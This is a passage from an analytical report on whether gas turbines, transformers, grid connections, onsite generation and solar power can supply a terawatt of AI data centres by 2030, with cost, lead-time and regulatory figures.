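| 156 GW (twice the plan) | 6 | about 4 |

The last column is optimistic because developers in a hurry often leave out the steam equipment. All the figures are for a terawatt of generator output, which would power somewhat less than a terawatt of data centres.

If assembly and testing take 12 to 18 months, only turbines that arrive by the end of 2029 have much chance of running by the end of 2030. If output rises steadily from 56 GW in 2026 to 78 GW in 2030, the three makers will deliver about 200 GW from 2027 to 2029. A third of that is 67 GW, or 100 to 120 GW if every plant has steam equipment. This would be a very large addition to the 89 GW of data centres that Nishball and colleagues count outside China, but reaching a terawatt would require adding more than 900 GW.

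AI companies could outbid other customers and take much more than a third. If they somehow took everything and built only combined-cycle plants, they would get 300 to 360 GW. To reach a terawatt by 2030 with gas turbines alone, manufacturers would have to deliver 1,000 GW in four years, increasing their output by 70% a year to about 470 GW in 2030. Their current plans imply growth of about 9% a year.

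### Two slumps

Turbine makers have expanded for a boom before. In the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent companies rushed to build gas plants that would sell power at market prices. They ordered turbines by the dozen, sometimes before they had a site, and makers sold places in the queue years in advance. As a result of this rush, American developers finished 57 GW of gas plants in 2002.

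By then the boom was ending. Developers had built far more capacity than the market needed, the price of gas rose, and the collapse of the energy trader Enron in December 2001 frightened lenders away from the whole industry. Developers cancelled orders, and several of the biggest later went bankrupt, including Mirant and NRG in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. GE collected termination fees from customers who cancelled, but its factories no longer had enough work. Some unused turbines spent years in storage.

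Orders from Asia and the Middle East brought a partial recovery, and GE bet that the recovery would continue when it bought the power business of the French company Alstom for about $10 billion in 2015. Demand for large turbines then fell again as solar and wind became cheap and electricity use stagnated in rich countries. In November 2017 Siemens estimated that the world would buy about 110 large turbines a year, while manufacturers had the technical capacity to make around 400. Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts, mostly in its power businesses, and a few weeks later GE announced 12,000 in its own power division. In 2018 GE wrote down the value of that division by about $22 billion.

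Suppliers also suffered. Foundries and forging companies that had bought equipment for the turbine market had to find other uses for it or shut it down, and experienced workers left. As late as 2023, Siemens Energy needed guarantees from the German government, mainly because of losses in its wind business. Managers who lived through this have good reason to doubt forecasts that demand will stay high for decades.

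A factory expansion also has to pay for itself after the backlog is gone. If the three makers could build 150 GW a year, they would clear the present 220 GW backlog in about eighteen months and then need 150 GW of new orders every year to stay busy. Orders are now close to that rate, but in 2017 Siemens expected perhaps a quarter of it. The factory's owner hopes for thirty years of work, but an AI company might need gas turbines for only a few years, until it can get power from the grid, solar farms or satellites.

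Keeping supply tight is also profitable. Siemens Energy's profit margin before special items more than doubled to 12.4% in the year to September 2026, and the company announced up to €9 billion of additional share buybacks, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). GE Vernova doubled its buyback authorization to $20 billion, Phillips reports. Both companies could afford larger turbine factories, but they are returning the money to shareholders, partly because they doubt that much bigger factories would be profitable and partly because the money can't quickly buy what they lack, such as qualified castings and experienced machinists.

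### Will high prices bring more turbines?

The rapid growth of the queue is some evidence that turbines are a hard limit. In October 2025, GE Vernova had sold most of its slots through 2028, according to Particle News. Nine months later, it was selling slots for 2031. More than two years of slots had sold in less than a year, while the makers' expansion plans hardly changed when a new customer could get a turbine. Musk sees power on the ground as a hard limit too, and the shortage of castings supports his view for the next two or three years.

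Nishball and colleagues' comparison with peak oil supports the opposite conclusion, and prices have risen. GE Vernova's managers told investors in October 2025 that they saw no decline in turbine prices and that reservations carried higher prices and margins than existing orders, according to a summary in StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. AI companies can pay even more. At $2,500 per kilowatt, more than twice what was normal a few years ago, a complete one-gigawatt gas plant would cost $2.5 billion, which is less than the revenue a gigawatt of AI capacity can earn in three months.

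Some manufacturers already plan to expand. Mitsubishi first planned to grow by 30%, then decided to double instead. Turbine buyers are also financially stronger than in 2000. Many buyers then were heavily indebted developers with no guaranteed customer for their electricity, while the cloud companies of 2026 have large profits and will use the power themselves. When they pay to reserve turbines, they take on some of the manufacturers' risk. They could go further by paying for a new foundry or signing a ten-year contract for turbines, which would address manufacturers' fear of another slump more directly than a high price for one machine.

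Smaller rivals are also gaining business. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has built turbines for decades, but it became a serious competitor for the largest machines only in 2016, when it took over designs that European regulators had made GE give up in the Alstom deal. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility completed its first large turbine of its own design in 2019, and in late 2025 it sold five 380 MW machines, or 1.9 GW in total, to an American technology company. Even several companies on Doosan's scale would add only a few gigawatts a year to the 56 GW. The smaller companies also often buy their castings from the same foundries as the big three.

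China could add to the supply of turbines. Its manufacturers have long built large turbines under foreign licences, and a Chinese-designed 300 MW machine first ran in 2024. If these turbines prove reliable, they could supply Chinese data centres and free some Western machines for other buyers. American developers would face tariffs and political objections if they tried to import Chinese turbines.

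The best argument that supply can grow is that the industry may once have had much more capacity. Siemens said in 2017 that manufacturers had the technical capacity to make 400 large turbines a year. At 250 MW each, that would be 100 GW, almost twice what the big three make today. The figure is a better guide to final assembly than to the supply of castings, and many of the workers and suppliers have since gone, but it suggests that output well above the present plan is physically possible. Doubling the plan by the early 2030s would be hard but conceivable.

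Getting there by 2030 is harder, because expansion takes time even when money is plentiful. New machine tools in an existing turbine factory can raise output within a year or two. A new foundry might take two years to build and another year to produce blades that a turbine maker will accept. If construction began at the start of 2027, the foundry's first blades would probably go into turbines in 2030, and those turbines would start generating in 2031.

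## How far do transformers and grid connections hold things back?

A new data centre can wait longer for a grid connection than a power plant developer waits for a turbine. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait for a connection is now about seven years, according to Nishball and colleagues. Electrical equipment causes less of the delay than studying connection requests, building new lines, and finding enough power plants to meet peak demand. Large transformers take two or three years to arrive, but dozens of companies make them, many of those companies are expanding, and the shortage may have begun to ease.

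### From the generator to the chip

A generator in a large power plant typically produces electricity at about 20,000 volts. Carrying a gigawatt at that voltage would take almost 29,000 amperes in each of a line's three conductors, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. To reduce this loss, a generator step-up transformer beside the plant raises the voltage, for example to 345,000 volts. This cuts the current to about 1,700 amperes and the energy lost in the same wire by a factor of about 300.

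Transmission lines meet at substations, where more transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers cut off any line that develops a fault. A high-voltage breaker has to stop tens of thousands of amperes within a few hundredths of a second. Most do this by pulling two contacts apart inside a gas that puts out the arc between them.

The data centre's own substation lowers the voltage to between 13,000 and 35,000 volts. Switchgear (metal cabinets full of breakers and switches) divides the power among the buildings, and smaller transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. If the grid fails, batteries take over instantly, and diesel generators usually start within a minute. Power supplies in the racks turn alternating current into direct current, and converters next to each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

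A site that makes its own power avoids the queue for a grid connection and doesn't need the long transmission line or the utility's substations. It still has to queue for equipment, including switchgear, breakers, smaller transformers and batteries, and it needs spare generators because it has no grid to fall back on. Heavy-duty turbines also need step-up transformers. Small engines and turbines often generate at 13,800 volts, so they can feed a nearby building directly, but a gigawatt campus usually needs a higher voltage to move power across the site.

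### Steel and copper

A transformer has two copper windings around a steel core. Alternating current in the first winding creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which produces a voltage in the second. If the second winding has ten times as many turns as the first, its voltage is ten times as high. The US Department of Energy calls a transformer large if it can handle at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 100 megawatts.

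A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains about 3% silicon. Steelmakers roll it into sheets about a quarter of a millimetre thick and heat them so that the crystals line up in one direction. The sheets then magnetize easily along that direction and waste little energy as heat, whereas a core of ordinary steel would overheat. Only a few companies make this steel, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only one in the United States.

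Most large transformers are custom designs, so factories can't automate much of the work. Skilled workers wind the copper and stack the core, then dry the assembly in a vacuum oven and test it at well above its normal voltage. To make more transformers, a factory needs more winders and test bays as well as more steel.

Copper is easier to buy, but almost everything in a data centre uses it. A Microsoft site near Chicago is often quoted as using 27 tonnes per megawatt. At that rate, a terawatt would need 27 million tonnes, about as much as the world refines in a year. Building it over four years would take about a quarter of each year's supply, enough to push prices up sharply. Nishball and colleagues report that copper prices had already risen by nearly 20% in a year. Owners can use less copper by distributing power inside the building as high-voltage direct current, which needs thinner cables,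 and by replacing copper network cables with optical ones.

### Waits, prices and new factories

The average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, a study by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The International Energy Agency reported in early 2025 that buyers of the largest transformers could wait up to four years. The table gives American figures for 2025, most of them from Wood Mackenzie as reported in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The figure for high-voltage breakers comes from Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times*, a weaker source that doesn't explain its method.

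| Equipment | Average wait | Price rise | Does a site with its own power need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformer | 144 weeks | 45% since 2019 | Yes, with large turbines |
| Other power transformers | 128 weeks | 77% since 2019 | Usually |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 12 to 18 months | 47% since 2021 (all breakers) | Only if it uses high voltage |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | 50% since 2021 (medium voltage) | Yes |

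Demand for transformers grew much faster than factory capacity. American demand for step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, mainly because every new solar or wind farm needs at least one. Demand for substation transformers rose by 116%. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply would fall 30% short of demand in 2025 and that imports would cover about 80% of the power transformers Americans bought.

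Higher steel and copper prices explain only part of the price rise. Makers' profit margins on power transformers have grown fourfold, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. Such margins attract investment, and manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American factories since 2023. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million plant in Virginia, due by 2028, and is nearly tripling its output of large transformers in Quebec. Siemens Energy expects its first American plant for large transformers, in North Carolina, to start production in early 2027. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030.

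Some people in the business deny there is a shortage. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He thinks the real obstacle is that utilities buy only from approved suppliers. Tarver earns 12 to 15% on each sale, so he has a reason to say this, and utilities have good reasons to be careful with a machine that should last forty years. But part of his argument has independent support. The research firm Rystad Energy found that shortages were starting to ease as buyers turned to factories with spare capacity in Turkey, China, South Korea and India, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. Prices and waits were still higher than before 2020.

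### How many transformers for a terawatt?

Suppose every large transformer handles 300 MVA. Step-up transformers for large turbines are often bigger, and those at data centres are often smaller. Power that travels over the grid typically passes through large transformers three times:

| Location | Transformers per gigawatt | Transformers per terawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | 4,000 |
| Substations along the way | 4 | 4,000 |
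| Data centre's own substation, with one spare | 5 | 5,000 |
| Total | 13 | 13,000 |

A site with its own heavy-duty turbines doesn't need the transformers in the middle row, so it needs about 9 transformers per gigawatt. Solar power needs more, because each farm's transformers must handle its maximum output. At a capacity factor of 25%, a terawatt of steady solar power would take about 16,000 step-up transformers instead of 4,000.

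The United States bought about 750 large power transformers in 2019, according to the Department of Energy. If demand for them has grown as fast as demand for substation transformers in general, and supply is 30% short of demand, the country now gets around 1,100 a year. At that rate, 13,000 would take about twelve years.

World production is several times larger. Power companies added about 800 GW of generating capacity in 2025. Perhaps 600 GW of that, excluding rooftop solar, needed step-up transformers, equivalent to 2,000 units of 300 MVA. If substations used another 2,000, the world made the equivalent of about 4,000 that year, and a terawatt would need a little over three years of world output. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily be 50% higher.

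On the four-year path to a terawatt, the 454 GW added in the last year would need 5,900 transformers, more than the world's estimated current annual production. But if the whole industry grew by 50% by 2030, as Siemens Energy plans to, and AI companies bought only the additional transformers, they would get about 5,000 from 2027 to 2030. Those would be enough for some 380 GW, much more than the gas turbines due in those years could power. Steel should not prevent this expansion either. The 13,000 large transformers for a terawatt would need around a million tonnes of core steel, at 60 to 120 tonnes each, and the smaller ones inside the data centres would need at least as much again. The world makes several million tonnes of this steel a year.

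However, much of that steel and many of those transformers come from China. US tariffs make them more expensive, and American projects that depend on federal tax credits can use only limited amounts of Chinese-linked equipment. Developers would find transformers easier to get for a data centre in China or the Gulf.

### Two different queues

Power plants wait in one queue for permission to feed electricity into the grid, and large customers wait in another for permission to take it out. Journalists sometimes confuse the power plant queue, which measures possible supply, with the customer queue, which measures possible demand.

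*Queued Up*, an annual report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the standard count of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. It found about 2,300 GW of plants and batteries in American queues at the end of 2024, far more than all the plants then running. Most of that capacity will never be built. Only about 13% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. Pandey and colleagues note from the laboratory's data that the time from application to operation has grown to five years for most kinds of plant.

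Reforming such a queue is slow too. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, including northern Virginia, won federal approval for a new process in November 2022 and began the changeover in July 2023, according to PJM (2025). Its reopened queue drew 811 projects totaling 220 GW, according to figures PJM announced in April 2026 and ENR reported in *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. PJM expects demand to grow by 30 GW by 2030, so it needs only a fraction of these projects, but it needs them soon. In June 2026 federal regulators approved a faster track for a limited number of plants that can add a lot of capacity quickly, according to Troutman Energy Report.

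Pandey and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that large customers had asked American utilities and grid operators for roughly a terawatt of supply. The total happens to match Musk's number, but it is poor evidence that anyone will build a terawatt, because developers don't know which utility will be quickest and ask several to supply the same project. Speculators apply too, since a place in the queue costs little and may become valuable. These extra requests lengthen the queue, which gives everyone a reason to apply in still more places.

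Much of a queue can be speculative. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024, but the applicants for 68% of that did not control any land for the project. In 2025 the utility began requiring data centres to commit to paying for most of the power they asked for, and its requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. If the rest of the country is similar, perhaps 300 to 450 GW of the terawatt is for serious plans. Some of those would still be duplicates, and others would fail for lack of chips or money.

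The largest queue is at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the Texas grid operator. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the demand ERCOT was studying once nearly tripled in eleven months, from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW, and that 80 of the projects were for more than a gigawatt each. By August 2026 the queue had reached 474 GW, roughly five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. But Texas approved barely more than a gigawatt in the year before Pandey and colleagues wrote.

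### How much room is left on the grid?

Nishball and colleagues estimate the spare capacity, or headroom, of the American regions with independent grid operators. They take the supply a region can rely on when demand peaks, then subtract the peak demand and the reserve the operator must hold. If a region can rely on 100 GW, expects a peak of 80 GW and must hold a 15% reserve, it needs 92 GW and has 8 GW of headroom. A 100 MW solar farm may count for 20 MW or less in this calculation, because demand often peaks around sunset.

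By this measure, headroom fell from 70.2 GW in 2021 to 18.3 GW in 2025 and 15.9 GW in 2026. The analysts expect it to turn negative in 2027 and reach a deficit of about 40 GW by 2030. The earlier figures seem to count only regions with a surplus, while the deficit also includes regions with a shortfall, so the drop may look steeper than it is. The estimate also leaves out most of the Southeast, where utilities run their own grids and many companies are building data centres.

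A deficit would not necessarily cause blackouts, because operators could add power plants, make new customers wait, or connect data centres that agree to cut demand at peak hours. But 16 GW is less than 2% of a terawatt, so nearly all of a terawatt would have to come from new power plants, even if every connection request were approved immediately.

Some developers save time by converting bitcoin mines, which already have grid connections and substations. Nishball and colleagues count about 2 GW of these conversions under contract by the end of 2026 and 5 GW by the end of 2027. Converted mines and other sites that already have power could add 8 to 10 GW before developers run out of good sites.

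### What regulators decided in 2026

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting large customers. FERC regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to customers, and data centres had mostly come under state rules. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains that the orders cover new customers that need at least 50 MW.

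FERC wants operators to finish most studies within 60 to 90 days and to demand larger financial commitments as a project advances, which should discourage speculators. It also wants the customer to pay if a utility builds equipment for a data centre that never opens. Customers could use any available capacity while they wait for upgrades. Operators should also consider studying a data centre and a nearby new power plant together. The plant could then at first generate only as much as the data centre uses, which would put less strain on the surrounding lines.

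The grid operators had until 17 August to respond to FERC, but they could ask for up to 90 more days (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). Five of them submitted reforms in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be a big improvement on the present wait if construction could keep up. Wilson and Li expect the orders to shorten the queues eventually but to have little immediate effect.

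Deciding who should lose power in a shortage is harder. PJM (2026) told FERC in July that it wanted to connect all large customers but make those without enough supply of their own cut their use first. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026).

Texas runs its own grid, mostly outside FERC's authority. State law requires developers of sites above 75 MW to show that they control the land, disclose similar requests elsewhere and pay at least $100,000 for a study, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A gigawatt of AI capacity could earn that fee back in about five minutes, so the land and disclosure requirements probably deter more speculators than the fee does.

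In June Texas's utility commission approved a process in which ERCOT, the grid operator, studies many projects at once instead of one by one. In July the commission required data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026). When the voltage dips, a data centre may switch to backup power to protect its equipment, and if many do so together, the sudden loss of demand can destabilize the grid. In 2024 about 1,500 MW of data centres in northern Virginia dropped off the grid at once in this way.

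Then on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott stopped all new data centre connections until the state had audited the projects in the queue. The research firm BNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Sonal Patel, 2026). *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported that ERCOT hoped to finish by then. In September, the commission adopted connection standards softer than its March draft. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start using their power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

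Even before the pause, ERCOT did not expect to publish a transmission plan for the first batch of projects until autumn 2027, according to Utility Dive's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). Utilities would then have to build the planned lines and substations. If that takes three years, projects that depend on them will connect in late 2030 or later, although most applicants in the Texas queue expect to be running by 2030. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside the process and can start as soon as it has its own power.

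## Can engines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries fill the gap?

A data centre can avoid the queues for grid connections and heavy-duty turbines by generating its own power with smaller turbines, gas engines or fuel cells. Dozens of companies make these, and customers can often get them within two years. Nishball and colleagues estimate that onsite generation supplied less than 7% of the AI data centre capacity added in 2025 and will supply half of the additions by 2028. Onsite generation, solar farms, batteries and better use of the existing grid could probably together support tens of gigawatts of new data centres a year by the end of the decade, but the four-year path to a terawatt would need 454 GW in its last year.

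### Why buyers will pay so much for power

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, argues that power shortages will delay American data centres by months, not years. US electricity generation and inflation-adjusted prices were flat over the same period, which suggests that the country lacked demand rather than the ability to build more power plants. Chips also cost an AI company about ten times as much as power, so even if electricity tripled in price, it would still cost far less than the chips.

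Nishball and colleagues compare fears of a power limit with "peak oil" and say that buyers turn to more expensive sources as the cheap ones run out. A site on the grid needs $12 billion to $15 billion of infrastructure per gigawatt. Onsite generation raises that to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and the cost would be higher still if equipment makers had to build new factories first. Nishball and colleagues still expect high prices to bring more power sooner than more chips, because many industries can supply power while a handful of companies control chipmaking.

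Extra fuel costs matter little beside the roughly $12 billion that a gigawatt of AI capacity can earn in a year. Onsite power costs $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour, and grid power already costs about $150 in some large American markets. If a buyer paid $50 more per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year would cost an extra $440 million, or about two weeks of revenue. The extra construction cost matters more, at about $4 billion per gigawatt. Nishball and colleagues value getting 200 MW running six months early at $400 million to $500 million, or $2 billion to $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Onsite generation therefore pays for itself if it saves roughly a year, and many American sites would wait five to seven years for the grid.

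Some people in the industry put a much higher price on delay. Bloom Energy's chief executive quoted Nvidia's chief executive as saying that each lost quarter costs a gigawatt data centre $10 billion (董, *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！”AI缺电焦虑引爆业绩，“储能妖股”Bloom Energy Q3营收狂飙138%*). Both companies sell equipment to these customers, so they have a reason to exaggerate. However, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026, *US Grid Constraints*) also think that the AI company Anthropic's sales imply tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt.

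*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the opposing view that electricity is the most binding limit on American computing. The disagreement is partly about scale. Epoch AI assumed that American AI would need 100 GW by 2030 and doubted forecasts of 250 GW. At a terawatt, AI companies might be just as willing to pay, but the supply of equipment could grow only as fast as factories expand.

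### Small turbines and engines

An aircraft-derived turbine is a jet engine with a longer shaft and a generator on the end. It can reach full power within ten minutes. Small industrial turbines run cooler and take about twenty minutes, but they are simpler to maintain. Both kinds travel on ordinary trucks, but they need heat-resistant blades, so the casting shortage still affects them.

A gas engine works like a car engine. Gas burns in a row of cylinders and drives pistons that turn a shaft. The metal stays at around 600 to 700°C, so most parts can be cast iron, steel or aluminium. Many companies make them, including Jenbacher, Caterpillar, Cummins and the ship-engine maker Wärtsilä. The smaller engines are nearly the same as the diesel generators that data centres already buy for backup. The drawback is that a 2 GW plant needs about 500 small engines, and a crew would have to service about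 40 of them every week.

Pandey and colleagues gave these prices and waits at the end of 2025:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt, installed | Delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30 to 60 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbine | 5 to 50 MW | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months | Weeks |
| Gas engine | 3 to 20 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months, including installation | Up to 10 months for the larger ones |
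| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000 to $4,000 | No estimate | Weeks |

Production figures are patchy. Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines made about 600 MW of turbines a year from 2020 to 2024. Caterpillar plans to raise its turbine output to 2.5 times the current level by 2030 and to double its engine output. ProEnergy rebuilds used engines from Boeing 747s. Boom Supersonic, which set out to build a supersonic airliner, now plans to make 200 MW of turbines in 2027, 1 GW in 2028 and 2 GW in 2029, but it was still testing the engine when it announced this. By the end of 2025, twelve suppliers had each won more than 400 MW of orders for American data centres, or more than 4.8 GW in total.

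By June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought that getting around the big turbine makers had proved "far easier than many had feared". They saw many more turbines for sale on the secondary market and had warned that orders for new gas turbines might be near a temporary peak. GE Vernova's backlog still grew by 16 GW that quarter, so orders had not yet peaked, but we would expect this kind of substitution from the price argument.

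Onsite plants also need spare machines. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 200 MW data centre would need nine 30 MW turbines, with seven running, one ready to start and one free for maintenance. In Shackelford County, Texas, the power company VoltaGrid is supplying 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing. Most of the difference is for cooling on hot days, and 10 to 17% is for spares.

Some customers now accept less reliable power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centres aim to be available only 99% of the time, which allows 88 hours of interruptions a year. Data centres traditionally aimed for 99.999%, which allows about five minutes. The lower target requires fewer spare generators, so the same factories can supply more data centres.

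### Fuel cells

A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons and passes through a hot ceramic sheet as charged particles. On the other side, it combines with hydrogen from the gas and releases electrons, which flow through a circuit as current. This still produces carbon dioxide but very little other air pollution, so permits are easier to get.

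The main supplier, Bloom Energy, also delivers quickly. 董 reports that it delivered power to an Oracle site in Utah in under two months. Oracle has since agreed to buy up to 2.8 GW of fuel cells, with 1.2 GW already under contract for 2026 and 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Agrees to Buy Power From Bloom for AI Data Centers* (2026).

Bloom Energy expected to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Increasing capacity to meet demand*. That is about as much as it had deployed in its whole history, which a Bloom investor presentation put at 2.05 GW. Its sales suggest that it actually makes somewhat less than 2 GW a year. Bloom Energy (2026) reported $935 million of product revenue for the second quarter, and 董 reports more than $1 billion for the third. If customers pay $3,000 per kilowatt for its fuel cells, Bloom is delivering 1.2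 to 1.4 GW a year.

The cells also wear out. Pandey and colleagues say each stack lasts five or six years, so a factory that makes 2 GW a year can sustain a fleet of only 10 to 12 GW before all its output goes to replacements. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* found that Bloom's systems in Delaware produced less than 95% of their rated output in 152 of 156 months. Hunterbrook has a sister investment fund that may bet against companies Hunterbrook covers, but the article's figures draw on operating records. A shortfall of a few per cent would matter less to an AI company than a year's delay, though the company would have to buy more cells.

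### How xAI got power in Memphis

In 2024 xAI built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 processors, in four months by renting its power plant. Solaris Energy Infrastructure supplied 16 MW turbines small enough for standard trucks, and VoltaGrid supplied 34 truck-mounted engine systems. By the end of 2025, xAI had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centres, according to Pandey and colleagues.

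Thousands of AI chips can pause or restart together, changing the site's demand by many megawatts in less than a second. Turbines can't follow such swings, so xAI added large Tesla batteries. The site has no diesel backup because a training run can resume from a saved copy after an outage. Once the site is connected to the grid, the turbines can serve as backup.

The shortcut caused a dispute over air pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and a large plant normally needs an air permit before it starts. Epoch AI notes that xAI deployed turbines before receiving permits. The company and local officials treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. Environmental lawyers and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued that dozens of turbines running together were a power plant and threatened to sue. In July 2025 the county issued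 a permit for 15 turbines. The same dispute arose in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI again ran turbines as temporary equipment while it sought permission for a permanent plant.

xAI's Memphis project shows that a determined company can find several hundred megawatts within months. It is weaker evidence that companies could find tens of gigawatts this way, because xAI rented existing machines, which left fewer for the next customer. Other companies have copied the approach, but with new equipment. Near Columbus, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building a 200 MW plant for Meta out of 30 turbines and engines of four models, apparently because those were the ones it could get. OpenAI and Oracle ordered 2.3 GW of onsite gas generation in Texas in October 2025.

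### Getting more from the existing grid

Converting a bitcoin mine costs $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, no more than an ordinary grid site. But Nishball and colleagues expect only about 8 GW of conversions by 2028. A conversion can make demand peaks worse, because many miners in Texas shut down when power is scarce and an AI company may not want to.

Flexible demand could free up far more capacity. Utilities build enough plants and lines for the hottest or coldest hours of the year and leave some of them idle the rest of the time. Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW and existing demand passes 90 GW in only 80 hours a year. The grid could supply another 10 GW of data centres if, during those 80 hours, they cut their use by the amount that other customers' demand exceeded 90 GW.

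*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), reports this calculation for 22 grid areas that account for 95% of American peak demand. The last column of the table is based on an assumed revenue of $12 billion a year per gigawatt.

| Share of yearly electricity use given up | New demand the grid could serve | Average length of a cut | Revenue lost per gigawatt each year |
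|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours | $30 million |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours | $60 million |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours | $120 million |

In nearly 90% of the affected hours, at least half of the new demand could stay on. These totals are much larger than the 16 GW of headroom that Nishball and colleagues estimate, because their figure assumes customers never cut back. But the larger totals don't account for limits on transmission lines or on how quickly power plants can start. The grid can provide this capacity only once, and even the largest total is about an eighth of a terawatt.

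In *If only data centers would participate in demand response*, Mytton dismisses demand response by data centres as academic and doubts that they will adopt it in any meaningful way. Cost is a poor reason to refuse, since losing $30 million a year is trivial compared with waiting several years for power. Data centres could also switch to batteries or generators instead of stopping work. Google has already agreed to cut demand when needed in Indiana and Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

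Rules and contracts are bigger obstacles. A year after the study, the Duke centre behind it explained that a grid operator can count on flexibility only if the customer makes a binding, enforceable commitment (Nicholas Institute, 2026). It said the next step was to demonstrate this in practice. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe flexibility could free up tens of gigawatts but are cautious about the near term. Federal regulators' rejection of most of PJM's plan in October supports their caution.

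### A solar farm for one gigawatt

A data centre could also avoid both the grid and most of the gas by building its own solar farm. Assume a sunny site in the American Southwest, where panels average 25% of their maximum output, and a data centre that always draws 1 GW:

- **Panels.** The data centre uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Four gigawatts of panels would produce exactly that on an average day, but batteries lose some energy and winter days are short. With 5 GW, average production is 30 GWh.
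- **Batteries.** On a winter day the panels may produce little for 16 hours, so the batteries must hold 16 GWh.
- **Land.** Epoch AI uses 30 square kilometres per gigawatt of panels. Five gigawatts would cover 150 square kilometres, two and a half times the area of Manhattan.
- **Gas backup.** One very cloudy day could empty the batteries. To keep running through a week of bad weather, the site needs almost 1 GW of generators, though they might supply only 10 to 20% of the year's electricity.

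The solar farm and batteries would cost $7.4 billion at assumed prices of $1 per watt and $150 per kilowatt-hour. Gas engines would add nearly $2 billion. The total is more than three times the price of a gas plant but less than a year of the data centre's revenue.

Epoch AI cites an earlier study that found room in the Southwest for more than 1,000 GW of data centres powered by such systems. That study estimated that a system could start running in about two years, although its separate estimates for permits and construction add up to two to four years. In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data centre that would run mainly on solar power.

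Reaching a terawatt would take a thousand of these sites. This section uses the IEA's counts of new solar capacity as a proxy for panel production, and the battery figures are rough estimates that include car batteries.

| | One gigawatt | One terawatt | World supply in 2025 | World supply in 2026 | Years of supply for a terawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 5 GW | 5,000 GW | 634 GW | 547 GW | 8 to 9 |
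| Batteries | 16 GWh | 16,000 GWh | about 2,000 GWh | about 2,500 GWh | 6 to 8 |
| Land | 150 km² | 150,000 km² | | | |
| Backup generators | 1 GW | 1,000 GW | | | |

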